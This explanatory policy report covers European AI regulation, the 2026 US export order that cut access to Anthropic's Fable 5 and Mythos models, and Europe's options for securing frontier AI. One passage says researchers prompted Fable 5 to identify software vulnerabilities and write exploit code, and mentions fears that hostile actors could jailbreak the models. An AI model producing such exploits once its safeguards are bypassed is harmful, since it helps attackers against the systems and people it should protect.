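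Common rules could plausibly save companies money, which fits Draghi's complaint about divided markets, but the savings depend on how many governments would otherwise have passed their own laws, and nobody knows that number. Commission staff estimated that supervising AI systems built on general-purpose models would take 55 people at the AI Office, compared with 117 at national authorities, saving about €3.7 million a year. That is a small sum, and it goes to governments. The benefit to companies also shrinks if national supervisors interpret the high-risk rules differently.

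A second argument is that reliable testing encourages people to use AI. A hospital cannot easily check a diagnostic program, so it may refuse to buy one until somebody it trusts has tested it. If trustworthy testing leads more hospitals to buy, developers earn more even after paying for the tests. Makers of medicines and aircraft probably benefit in this way. The evidence for AI is mostly surveys in which people say that safeguards would make them more willing to use it, and these answers do not reliably predict what hospitals will buy.

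Current adoption figures are weak evidence on whether common safety rules make Europe less competitive. According to Eurostat, 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was about 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania. Both countries are under the same EU law, so the difference must come from something else, such as skills, income or the mix of industries. Common rules evidently do not prevent high adoption, but the figures are not evidence that they cause it.

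### What data would separate the causes?

The postponed high-risk rules offer the best opportunity to test whether regulation reduces funding. Researchers could follow start-ups with high-risk products and similar ones with low-risk products, in the EU and in Britain, from now until well after the December 2027 deadline. Capital, energy prices and market size affect both groups within each country. If funding for the high-risk group fell only in the EU and only around the deadline, regulation would be the likely cause. The German classification of 628 start-ups is a useful starting point. Researchers would have to allow for companies that release products early to avoid the new duties.

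Explaining launch delays would require a public record of when each AI product launched in the United States, Britain, Norway and the EU, and of the reasons companies gave for any delay. Norway applies the GDPR but not yet the AI Act, so a product that launched on time there but late in the EU would suggest that privacy law did not cause the delay. There may be few such cases, though, because companies often treat Norway and the EU as one market.

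Comparisons within the EU can help separate the effects of energy and finance from those of regulation. France and Ireland are both subject to the AI Act but have very different grids, so the Act cannot explain a persistent gap in how quickly their data centres open. To test the role of capital, researchers could compare European start-ups that narrowly won a large public investment with those that narrowly missed one. If the winners grew as fast as their American competitors while still subject to European rules, lack of money would be a better explanation than regulation for the slower growth of other European start-ups.

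## What did the loss of access to American models in 2026 show?

Before 2026, European law or a company's objection to it caused most delays in AI products reaching Europe. In 2026 Europeans went without some of the most capable American models for reasons largely unrelated to EU rules. In April Anthropic left EU bodies and European banks off the list of organisations that could use its Mythos model. In June the US government barred all foreigners from two newer Anthropic models for 18 days. Better preparation in Europe might have shortened the wait for Mythos, but it is hard to see what European position would have stopped the June order.

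### Mythos and the spring negotiations

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anyone who can find such flaws can also exploit them, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before other developers built similar models.

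In Europe, only British organisations received early access to Mythos, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*. The UK's testing institute, AISI, was among them. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reports that the largest American banks had access while European banks did not. European banks still benefited when others fixed shared software such as Windows, but they could not use Mythos to check the software they had written themselves, much of it old.

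The exclusion has two plausible explanations. Schaefer reports that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. He also quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, who thought Anthropic might want the best outside testers with the least risk of leaks. Law called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said AISI had "a proven track record".

In the second week of May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's dealings with governments, offered the Commission a model that finds software flaws. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the company had also started contacting member states. The Commission had by then met Anthropic four or five times without gaining access, so rivalry between the two American companies had done more for the EU than its own diplomacy.

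Members of the European Parliament were getting impatient. Anthropic declined an invitation to a committee hearing in early May, citing short notice. That month 30 members from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, asking for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to be given access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, was less worried. He told the hearing that companies were already patching their systems with less sophisticated models and that Mythos was not "doomsday".

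Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May. Four days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would allow ENISA to join the programme. Anthropic then announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

But ENISA had only an offer of access. Pisonero Hernández wrote in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on arrangements for secure access. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* cites a Financial Times report that it was unclear how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model. The concern is reasonable, because an agency that uses a foreign company's model to look for vulnerabilities in its network may reveal them to that company.

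### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too, because US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

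The government cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The letter gave no details, Anthropic said that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The trigger turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

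Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this was dangerous. The company gave the same exploit task to other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier for others to check. If it is right, the order deprived users of a product while attackers could still get the same capability from other models.

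AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that the administration may have wanted Fable 5 offline for everybody and used export controls because they were available. If so, Europeans were not the target, and concessions from Europe would have been irrelevant.

Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview after the shutdown, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Press reports say that ENISA was cut off, but it had still been negotiating terms a week earlier, so it probably lost a promise of access rather than a working account.

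### How access came back

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. (Some accounts date this to 30 June, but Anthropic gives the earlier date.) On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave his reasons for lifting the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to do this or if circumstances change. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the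 reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It promised American agencies earlier access to its most capable models, but made none of these commitments to a European government.

Mythos 5 did not become available in Europe when the controls ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government about access for international partners. On 10 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

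That was 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The export order was in force for 18 of those days, or about 12%. That share understates Washington's influence, because American officials also had a say before and after the order. Still, most of the EU's wait came from Anthropic's choice of partners and the negotiations over terms, not from the ban that caused the outcry.

ENISA's access is also limited. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency is allowed to use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. In October Anthropic included Mythos 5.1 in a programme for security professionals and said that existing Glasswing members would move into that programme. ENISA may therefore have the newer model by now if Anthropic counts it as a Glasswing member.

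OpenAI was much quicker. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week.

### Who spoke for Europe?

| Who | What they asked for | What they got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | Mythos for ENISA; in June, equal treatment for partners | An offer from Anthropic around 1 June; no exemption from the US order |
| ENISA | Terms for using Mythos securely | Mythos 5 by 10 September, for defensive use |
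| France | Access for "trusted partners", raised at the G7 summit | No separate arrangement reported before the order ended |
| United Kingdom | Reportedly, an exemption for British users | Reportedly, a refusal |
| European Parliament | Access for ENISA; answers from Anthropic | A hearing on 14 July |

The Commission protested the order within two days but made no threats. Its spokesperson, Regnier, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. Virkkunen raised the ban with the Trump administration and with Anthropic, PYMNTS reported in *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*.

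President Macron hosted the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June and led a discussion of how to supply the most advanced models through trusted partners. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he planned to push for European access.

Britain's case is less clear because accounts conflict over whether it sought an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* says that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied the White House for one, and that a source gave him "zero chance". American officials indicated that any relief would probably apply to every country. *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (Miller, 2026) reports that the British government denied Starmer had asked for an exemption. Either way, British users regained access to Fable 5 at the same time as everyone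 else.

Britain's advantage was in testing. AISI had worked on the first Mythos model, and it helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. But The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic left AISI out of tests of the September version of Mythos, although AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The reason may be the White House's request that month to withhold new models from AISI.

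### Parliament's questions and the sovereignty proposals

Parliament's internal market committee held its hearing with Anthropic on 14 July, two weeks after the ban ended. The committee had asked for the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, asked how the company would protect Europeans as well as Americans and prevent anyone from using the model as a geopolitical weapon. Greenberg said that Anthropic was working with the US government on a framework to make access more predictable. He could not have promised much more, because the company cannot bind the Commerce Department. Van Sparrentak told Politico afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

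Elsewhere, the reaction was mostly about independence. In France, politicians as politically distant as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella called for European control over AI, as did Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Some European lawmakers began to speak of an American "kill switch".

The Commission's main proposed response is the Tech Sovereignty Package, a set of June measures to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that the package and the EU's next long-term budget put more resources into technology. The ban strengthened the case for these plans, but they predate it. A week after the order, AI Frontiers was already complaining about repeated delays to the Cloud and AI Development Act, one of the Commission's planned laws.

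The digital omnibus took about seven months, even though it was a narrow amendment with a hard deadline. The broader package from June is therefore very probably still in negotiation in early December, and it will not affect access to the next few American models.

A less ambitious plan, the action plan on cybersecurity and AI that the Commission published in July, may matter sooner. It includes a blueprint for how European bodies should get access to advanced models. The Commission and ENISA are also building a secure testing platform with the EU's Joint Research Centre, which they expect to finish by the end of 2026. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told the July hearing that the blueprint would help choose trusted users. ENISA and Anthropic had to work out these arrangements from scratch over the summer.

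### Would a common front have changed anything?

Many Europeans concluded that they had bargained badly because they were divided. The events of June seem to support this, as the Commission wanted equal treatment, Macron wanted a channel for trusted partners, and London reportedly wanted an exception for itself. AI Frontiers argues for coordination that would also include countries such as Japan, South Korea and Canada. American developers rely on these countries and on Europe for chip-making equipment, testing expertise and revenue, so together they would be harder to ignore.

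The events of spring 2026 don't fit this view well. The Commission was already negotiating on behalf of an EU agency, yet that agency waited five months. Britain negotiated alone and got access first, probably because it had an institute whose work Anthropic knew. The 27 EU countries had no experienced testers, so their joint request carried less weight than Britain's.

A gloomier conclusion is that no European position could have changed an American security decision. The evidence for this is strong in the case of the 12 June order, which came three days after the launch and took effect immediately, leaving no chance to negotiate beforehand. Britain had helped test the model but got no better treatment than anyone else. The administration also had reasons to retreat that were unrelated to Europe, since it had locked Anthropic's foreign engineers out of their own models and more than 100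 cybersecurity experts had objected. President Trump's attitude appeared to soften after he met Amodei in Evian, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Macron's hosting of that summit is about the closest thing to European influence on the public record.

Europe did have some influence over its access to American models in 2026. Anthropic's offer to ENISA came after weeks of requests from the Commission, and the delay that followed was partly over practical terms that Europe could have settled in advance. If the secure testing platform had existed in April, the Commission could have answered some of the questions about leaks that it was still discussing in June.

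The Commission's position also became stronger on 2 August, when its power to demand access to models took effect. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 within six weeks. The timing suggests the power may have helped, but the Commission has not said whether it did, and OpenAI had been offering models since May, before the power took effect. The power also applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover a developer that supplies nobody in the EU, even though Europe's complaint is that it has been left out.

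The loss of access in June did not show whether European governments would stay united under pressure, because Washington offered none of them a separate deal. If it had offered Fable 5 to any government that would oppose strict enforcement of the AI Act, a country with many companies that depended on the model would have had a real reason to accept, and its partners would have lost its vote. Such an offer is possible because the Commerce Department has kept the power to bring the controls back. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. That volatility also gives governments a reason to be wary of conceding much for an American promise of access.

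### Why testers and customers need different access

A software company in Lyon that lost Fable 5 in June could switch the same day to Claude Opus 4.8, which was still running, or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers considered comparable. Its work might have become a little slower or worse. AI Frontiers concluded that these substitutes kept the short-term damage to Europe's economy modest, except in some areas of cyber defence. A public testing institute has no such substitute, because it cannot learn what Mythos 5 can do by testing Opus 4.8.

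The two also need different things from a developer. The company in Lyon needs a model with its safeguards on, available every working day at a price it can afford. Testers need a version with fewer safeguards, preferably before release, and may need it for only a few weeks. They also need permission to attack it and report what they find.

The United States should find it easier to grant access to testers than to the general public. A government can vet a few dozen specialists and make them work in a secure building, but it cannot do this with the hundreds of millions of people who, according to Anthropic, could use Fable 5. An order based on nationality does not distinguish between these groups. On 12 June, neither a British official who had helped test the safeguards nor an anonymous hacker abroad had the right to use Fable 5.

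The US government's own plans put European testers further back in the queue for American models. Under an executive order from early June, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before they release it to trusted partners. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that a classified threshold determines which models qualify. A European institute could therefore have to wait for a model without knowing the criterion behind the delay.

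European customers regained access to their model on 1 July, 71 days before the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5. The reverse order would have been better for safety. It is also unclear how much testing ENISA can do, because neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of the model ENISA received. Using Mythos 5 to scan a power company's software is defensive, but testing how dangerous the model is by trying to make it break into the company might not count as defensive. If ENISA is allowed to do only the scanning, the EU has a good security tool but still lacks a tester doing the work that AISI did in the spring.

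## Should Europe build frontier AI jointly or secure access to foreign models?

Securing access to foreign models is the more realistic choice for Europe for now. A serious attempt to match the leading developers could cost about €800 billion in its first three years, while the EU has firmly committed about €1 billion to its gigafactories. But foreign companies and governments can withdraw access, as Europeans learned in June. Europe could also use its own computers to run specialised models or open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is cheap and hard for outsiders to stop, but the models are weaker.

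| | Joint frontier project | Guaranteed access | Open-weight or specialised models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | About €800 billion over three years | Sites, electricity and fast permits; companies pay for most of the data centres | Thousands of euros to adapt a model, billions for a network of computers |
| Time | Several years, with no certainty of catching up | Months to negotiate, but years if the deal depends on a new data centre | Weeks or months |
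| Remaining dependence | Foreign chips | The developer and its government | Foreign chips, and whoever releases the next model |
| Effect on safety | More European expertise and control, but perhaps one more competitor | Relies on the developer's safeguards; could include testing rights | Anyone can inspect the model, alter it or remove its safeguards |

The €800 billion is a published estimate. The times are rough judgements.

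### The Transformative AI Strategy

The fullest case for putting access first is *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which a group of economists, politicians and AI researchers published on 14 September 2026. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's Council of Economic Experts, convened the group. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a small Berlin think tank that works on AI risks, edited the text. The paper's 14-member senior council includes the economists Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar.

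The strategy has no official status, and no government, company or EU institution paid for it. Industry experts such as Anton Osika of the Swedish company Lovable could comment on drafts but had no vote or veto. Schnitzer and colleagues say the strategy is "not a consensus document", so Acemoglu's name on the list does not mean he accepts every number in the strategy.

By "transformative AI" they mean systems that change the economy, science and geopolitics much faster than any earlier technology did. Their case for acting now rests on four claims, which they admit are open to challenge, according to Nič (2026), in *Evropa a špičková AI*:

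1. Transformative AI could arrive within a few years.
2. Access to the best models will then be essential for prosperity and sovereignty.
3. Europe has not reliably secured this access.
4. Europe will therefore depend on decisions by foreign governments and companies.

The events of 2026 support the third claim well. The first claim is the most uncertain, and a reader who rejects it has much less reason to hurry. The group replies that Europe cannot wait until such AI arrives to start preparing, because a data centre takes years to build. Many of the proposals, such as faster permits and better protection against cyberattacks, would be useful even if progress slowed.

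#### The three pillars

The strategy has three pillars: securing access to frontier AI, building economic strength, and safety. Together they contain more than 40 recommendations to the EU and its member states. trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) lists five of the main ones:

- form an alliance of member states to secure supply chains;
- bring leading AI experts and technology into European institutions;
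- make AI data centres easier to build;
- protect critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks;
- make Europe the world leader in testing and security technology for AI.

The alliance would include only willing states, so it would not have to wait for all 27 EU members to agree. It would bargain for access using Europe's strong positions in the supply chain, above all ASML's chipmaking machines. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports another target, for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI data-centre capacity by 2030. Europe would have to triple its present share while the world total is growing quickly.

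Schnitzer told journalists that Europe needs another 45 gigawatts of power for data centres by 2030 to avoid depending on foreign countries for this infrastructure. She put the investment at about €1.3 trillion and said European companies could not raise it alone. The group therefore wants more foreign investment. The independence it has in mind is fairly limited, because American companies would own much of the new capacity, although it would be located in Europe and use European electricity.

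The analysis excludes some large subjects, including military AI, the spread of AI through the economy, and who gets the gains. Of these, military AI matters most to the choice between building models and securing access to foreign ones, because an army that relies on a foreign model has a much stronger reason to want a domestic one than a bank or a hospital does.

#### Why access comes first

The group puts access before a European frontier model because of the cost. A frontier project costing €800 billion over three years would take about €267 billion a year. The Commission has proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for everything the EU does in 2028–2034, or about €285 billion a year, so the project would nearly double the EU's annual spending.

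The group seems to have estimated the cost of a lasting rival to the American laboratories, which is far more than a single model would cost. In 2023, The Future Society put that at about €2 billion for a model trained with 10^26 operations. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier also has to run experiments, serve customers and train the next model while its rivals keep expanding. Schnitzer's figures imply a price of about €29 billion per gigawatt of data centres (1,300 ÷ 45), so €800 billion would buy at most 28 gigawatts, more than 20 times the capacity planned for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas.

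Nič reports that the group thinks a half-hearted attempt to build frontier AI would probably be the worst choice. That seems right, because a government that spent €50 billion on a model two years behind the leaders would still have to buy access to the better ones, with less money left to do so.

Other experts had reached similar conclusions. Martens (2024), of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, judged that catching up with the largest computing centres was already too expensive for EU budgets, and he later advised on the strategy. Experts convened by the AI Office also wanted the EU to secure access to frontier AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. Some of them would add selective investment in high-risk research where Europe might lead, including alternatives to today's methods. This is a sensible compromise, because an EU research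 programme could afford several such projects without trying to match American spending on computers.

### Would "compute for access" work?

The central proposal is a trade called "compute for access". American and Chinese companies are short of places where they can connect a data centre to the grid quickly. France, Scandinavia and the Iberian peninsula have cheap electricity, and Germany and Poland have old industrial sites with large grid connections. A host country would offer a site and a fast permit. In return, the company would guarantee access to its models on the same terms its domestic customers get, including access to restricted programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing.

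If the company broke the contract, it would lose its favourable electricity supply. In an extreme case, the host could redirect the chips to other users. The company would have tens of billions of euros' worth of buildings and equipment in Europe and could not easily move them.

Such a contract would have been useful in April, when Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos. If Spain had hosted a large Anthropic data centre under these terms, Spanish banks could have demanded access to the model at the same time as American banks. That would have addressed the main cause of the EU's wait for Mythos.

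Spain's leverage from hosting an American company's data centre would have been less useful in June. When the US Commerce Department bars foreigners from a model, the company has to comply, regardless of what it has promised Spain. Spain could cut off the data centre's electricity, but that would not restore access to the model. The threat might still make Washington hesitate if American customers relied on the data centre, and it would give the company a good reason to lobby against the ban. This gives Spain some protection, but it is far from a guarantee of access.

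Competition between hosts is another weakness, because a developer that dislikes Spain's terms can ask Portugal or Norway for a site with fewer conditions. The host countries would have to agree on common minimum terms. They would also have to agree on who benefits, because a contract that guarantees access only for Spain doesn't help Estonia, which might have to accept higher electricity prices or support the alliance politically.

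#### What is a site worth?

Electricity costs a data centre little compared with what it earns. According to ECFR's *Tomorrow’s market today*, a megawatt-hour cost about $95 on European wholesale markets in 2025, and a company that used it to run the newest chips and rented them out at Amazon's list prices could earn about $8,540 in revenue. Most of that revenue pays for the chips, and large customers get discounts, so the profit is much smaller. Even so, doubling the electricity price would take only about another 1% of the revenue. A host country therefore has little reason to offer cheap power, but it can charge a high price for an early connection to the grid.

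People living near the site would bear some of the burden. Kapoor (2026) writes in *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* that one planned German data centre will use as much electricity as 600,000 households and employ around 120 people. He wants developers to help pay for grid expansion and add renewable generation. A government could include these conditions in the contract that guarantees access, though each one would use up some of its bargaining power.

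In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) rejects this kind of bargain. Her main target is the Europe 2031 scenario, which she says would have Europe concede almost anything for access, including energy and permitting incentives for the largest American cloud companies. She thinks it is dangerous to let European factories integrate frontier language models. A machine maker that builds its production line around one American model may well find it expensive to switch, and its supplier would know that. But if Europe refused to trade, its customers would be just as dependent and would have no contract. Caffarra's objection is strongest as a warning against conceding too much, and it supports using several suppliers.

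### Open-weight and specialised models

Once a European hospital has downloaded a model's weights, no foreign government can switch off its copy. The computing needed to adapt such a model is cheap. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 operations, by the formula given earlier. This is less than a thousandth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A single Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the job takes about 4,200 chip-hours, which cost roughly €10,000 if a chip rents for €2.50 an hour. Good training data and staff will usually cost more.

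The EU is building computers suited to joint AI development. The European Commission's *What the EU does* describes 19 "AI factories" in 16 member states, which combine public supercomputers with data and training. They are smaller than the planned gigafactories, and the Commission expected most of them to be running by the end of 2026. Kapoor puts investment in the network at about €10 billion for 2021–2027.

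Caudron argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Europe's main strategy should be to stop chasing the most powerful models and concentrate on the most useful ones and on getting people to adopt them. He is probably right about many tasks. A town hall sorting letters or a factory inspecting welds doesn't need the best model.

For harder work, however, customers' spending suggests that they value frontier models far more than weaker ones. Nič reports the strategy's estimate that the market pays a hundred times more for American frontier models than for a European "fast follower". The AI Office's experts called non-frontier models an imperfect substitute. Cyber defence is the clearest case, since a bank that searches its software for flaws with last year's model may miss one that an attacker finds with this year's.

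Relying on open-weight models would still leave Europe dependent on foreign developers. Many of the strongest ones come from China, and if a developer stops publishing its weights, users are left with a model that becomes outdated. Open weights also have both benefits and risks for safety. Researchers can examine a downloaded model closely without the developer's permission, but anyone can remove its safeguards, and the publisher cannot recall it if it proves dangerous.

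### What would a "CERN for AI" be?

Supporters of a joint project often invoke CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They mean rather different things by it.

When von der Leyen launched the gigafactory plan in Paris in February 2025, she called it "akin to a CERN for AI" and promised the world's largest public-private partnership for trustworthy AI (von der Leyen, 2025). The gigafactories would provide shared computers but no common research programme. A second Commission project, RAISE, started in November 2025 with €107 million and pools computing, data and funding for scientists who use AI.

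The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants an institution that develops models itself. Its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* links the proposal to Europe's lack of trustworthy AI of its own. In its earlier plan, the think tank estimated the cost at roughly €30–35 billion over the first three years, about a twenty-fifth of the Transformative AI Strategy's figure. Leading developers have spent heavily since then, which may explain part of the gap, and the two groups may also define success differently.

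Two proposals from 2023 put safety first. Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested an international AI Safety Project that would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models so they could work on safeguards. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, an international consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to build advanced AI. MAGIC would reduce the number of competitors, but Europe could not create it without American and Chinese consent.

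#### How CERN pools money and decisions

CERN is a treaty organisation with 25 member states, including Britain, Norway and Switzerland. Each state contributes according to its national income, and none has to pay more than a quarter of the budget. Each has one vote in the governing council, even Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget. The council can adopt a budget by a two-thirds majority, so no state can block it alone.

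This arrangement would solve some problems for a joint AI project. Britain and Norway could join as full members, which the EU's own institutions don't allow. One reluctant country could not block the project's funding every year, and the treaty would protect the project when governments change. The project's size is a difficulty, however. CERN's budget is about €1.3 billion a year, and the frontier project would cost around 200 times as much. If countries contributed in the same proportions as they do to CERN, Germany would pay about €160 billion over three years.

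Secrecy would cause more trouble. CERN's founding convention excludes work for military requirements and obliges the laboratory to publish its results, which is largely why governments trust one another there. An AI laboratory could not publish the weights of a model that helps people make weapons. Its member governments would have to decide who may hold a copy. Some would want one for their intelligence services, and each additional copy would increase the risk of theft.

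CERN also has no customers, whereas a frontier laboratory could sell its models to offset some of its costs. But it would then be using public money to compete with the French company Mistral, so France would have a reason to oppose it. The members could instead license the models to European companies, but they would first have to agree on prices and on who gets the revenue.

Frontier AI also requires more frequent investment than CERN does. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, started it in 2008 and expect to use it into the 2040s, and no better collider is about to open. AI chips fall behind within a few years, so member states would have to keep buying new ones to stay at the frontier. If their council needed two years to agree on each purchase, they would always be late.

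### What is Europe actually building?

The main joint project under way is the plan to build seven gigafactories. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and be about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). The Commission opened the bidding on 30 July 2026, more than 17 months after von der Leyen announced the idea.

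Little of the €30 billion that she cited in Dublin is firmly committed. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and participating states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than paying to build it. The private owners use that promise to help raise the construction money. The EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and the participating states must at least match them.

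| Sum | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €1 billion | EU purchases of computing time in the first phase | Committed in the current EU budget |
| At least €1 billion | Matching purchases by participating states | National pledges attached to the tender |
| €4 billion | EU purchases in the expansion phase | Depends on the 2028–2034 budget |
| At least €4 billion | Matching state purchases for the expansion | Depends on the expansion going ahead |
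| €20 billion | Private investment in the seven sites | Hoped for |
| €500 billion | Technological sovereignty in general | Von der Leyen's estimate of the need |

The first five rows add up to the €30 billion, of which the EU has committed about 3%. The headline numbers have confused people since the start. Agence Europe's *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative* reports that the same Paris speech in 2025 launched InvestAI, a programme to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for gigafactories. Companies and investors pledged three quarters of the €200 billion. Warso (2026) complains in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* that the Commission habitually assembles such totals from money it has already committed elsewhere.

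The delay comes from a dispute over how much of the next long-term budget should go to competitiveness, and the budget needs unanimous approval. Costa told leaders in Dublin that the proposed European Competitiveness Fund, part of that budget, would play a decisive role in investment, Xinhua reported. The Commission's 2025 proposal put the fund at about €409 billion over seven years, including research, and AI would compete with defence, energy and biotechnology for a share. Von der Leyen promised an ambitious financing proposal for the leaders' next meeting, but the Dublin meeting produced no new binding commitments, according to Zhao and colleagues.

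Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, invited European technology leaders to a "Tech Creators" meeting planned for 2 December in Paris. Macron wants European AI companies to find computing power, capital and customers in Europe. As of 5 December, no funding commitments from the meeting seem to have been made public.

#### Seven sites and one American campus

At Schnitzer's implied price of €29 billion per gigawatt, €30 billion would buy about one gigawatt of capacity. The Abilene campus alone was planned for about 1.2 gigawatts, so all seven gigafactories together would be slightly smaller than one leading American site, and each would have about an eighth of its power. Frontier models are easier to train when the chips are close together, so splitting the capacity across seven sites is a disadvantage. Newer chips will do more with the same electricity, which helps the later European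 sites, but American companies will be buying those chips too.

Europe's sites would also open late. The Commission wants them running by mid-2028, according to Stan (2026), in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*. On 30 November the EU's special envoy for AI industrial strategy said that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, as reported in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If the envoy is right, the gigafactories will open just after the chance has gone. (The envoy's own proposals were simpler rules, faster certification and more investment.)

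The gigafactories would also leave Europe dependent on American technology. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips would still be American. The tender also lets large American cloud companies be the main early customers, and Open Future found that the services they offer from the sites may not be covered by the project's sovereignty conditions. A bidder may need such a customer to make the site profitable. The EU could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return, which would turn this weakness of the tender into a small version of compute for access.

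CEPS also criticises plans to put many AI facilities far from established research centres. Spreading sites across the continent makes it easier to win support from 27 governments, but researchers may not want to move there.

### Where does Mistral stand?

Mistral is Europe's strongest independent model developer, but it is far behind the frontier. In late October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, though parameter count is a poor measure of quality. McNeil had written in July that Mistral had not kept pace with OpenAI or with Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek.

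Mistral has far less funding than its American rivals. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML. This is about 0.2% of the €800 billion that a serious frontier attempt would cost, according to the strategy. Nič estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn around $100 billion a year, and that all European model developers combined earn less than 2% of that.

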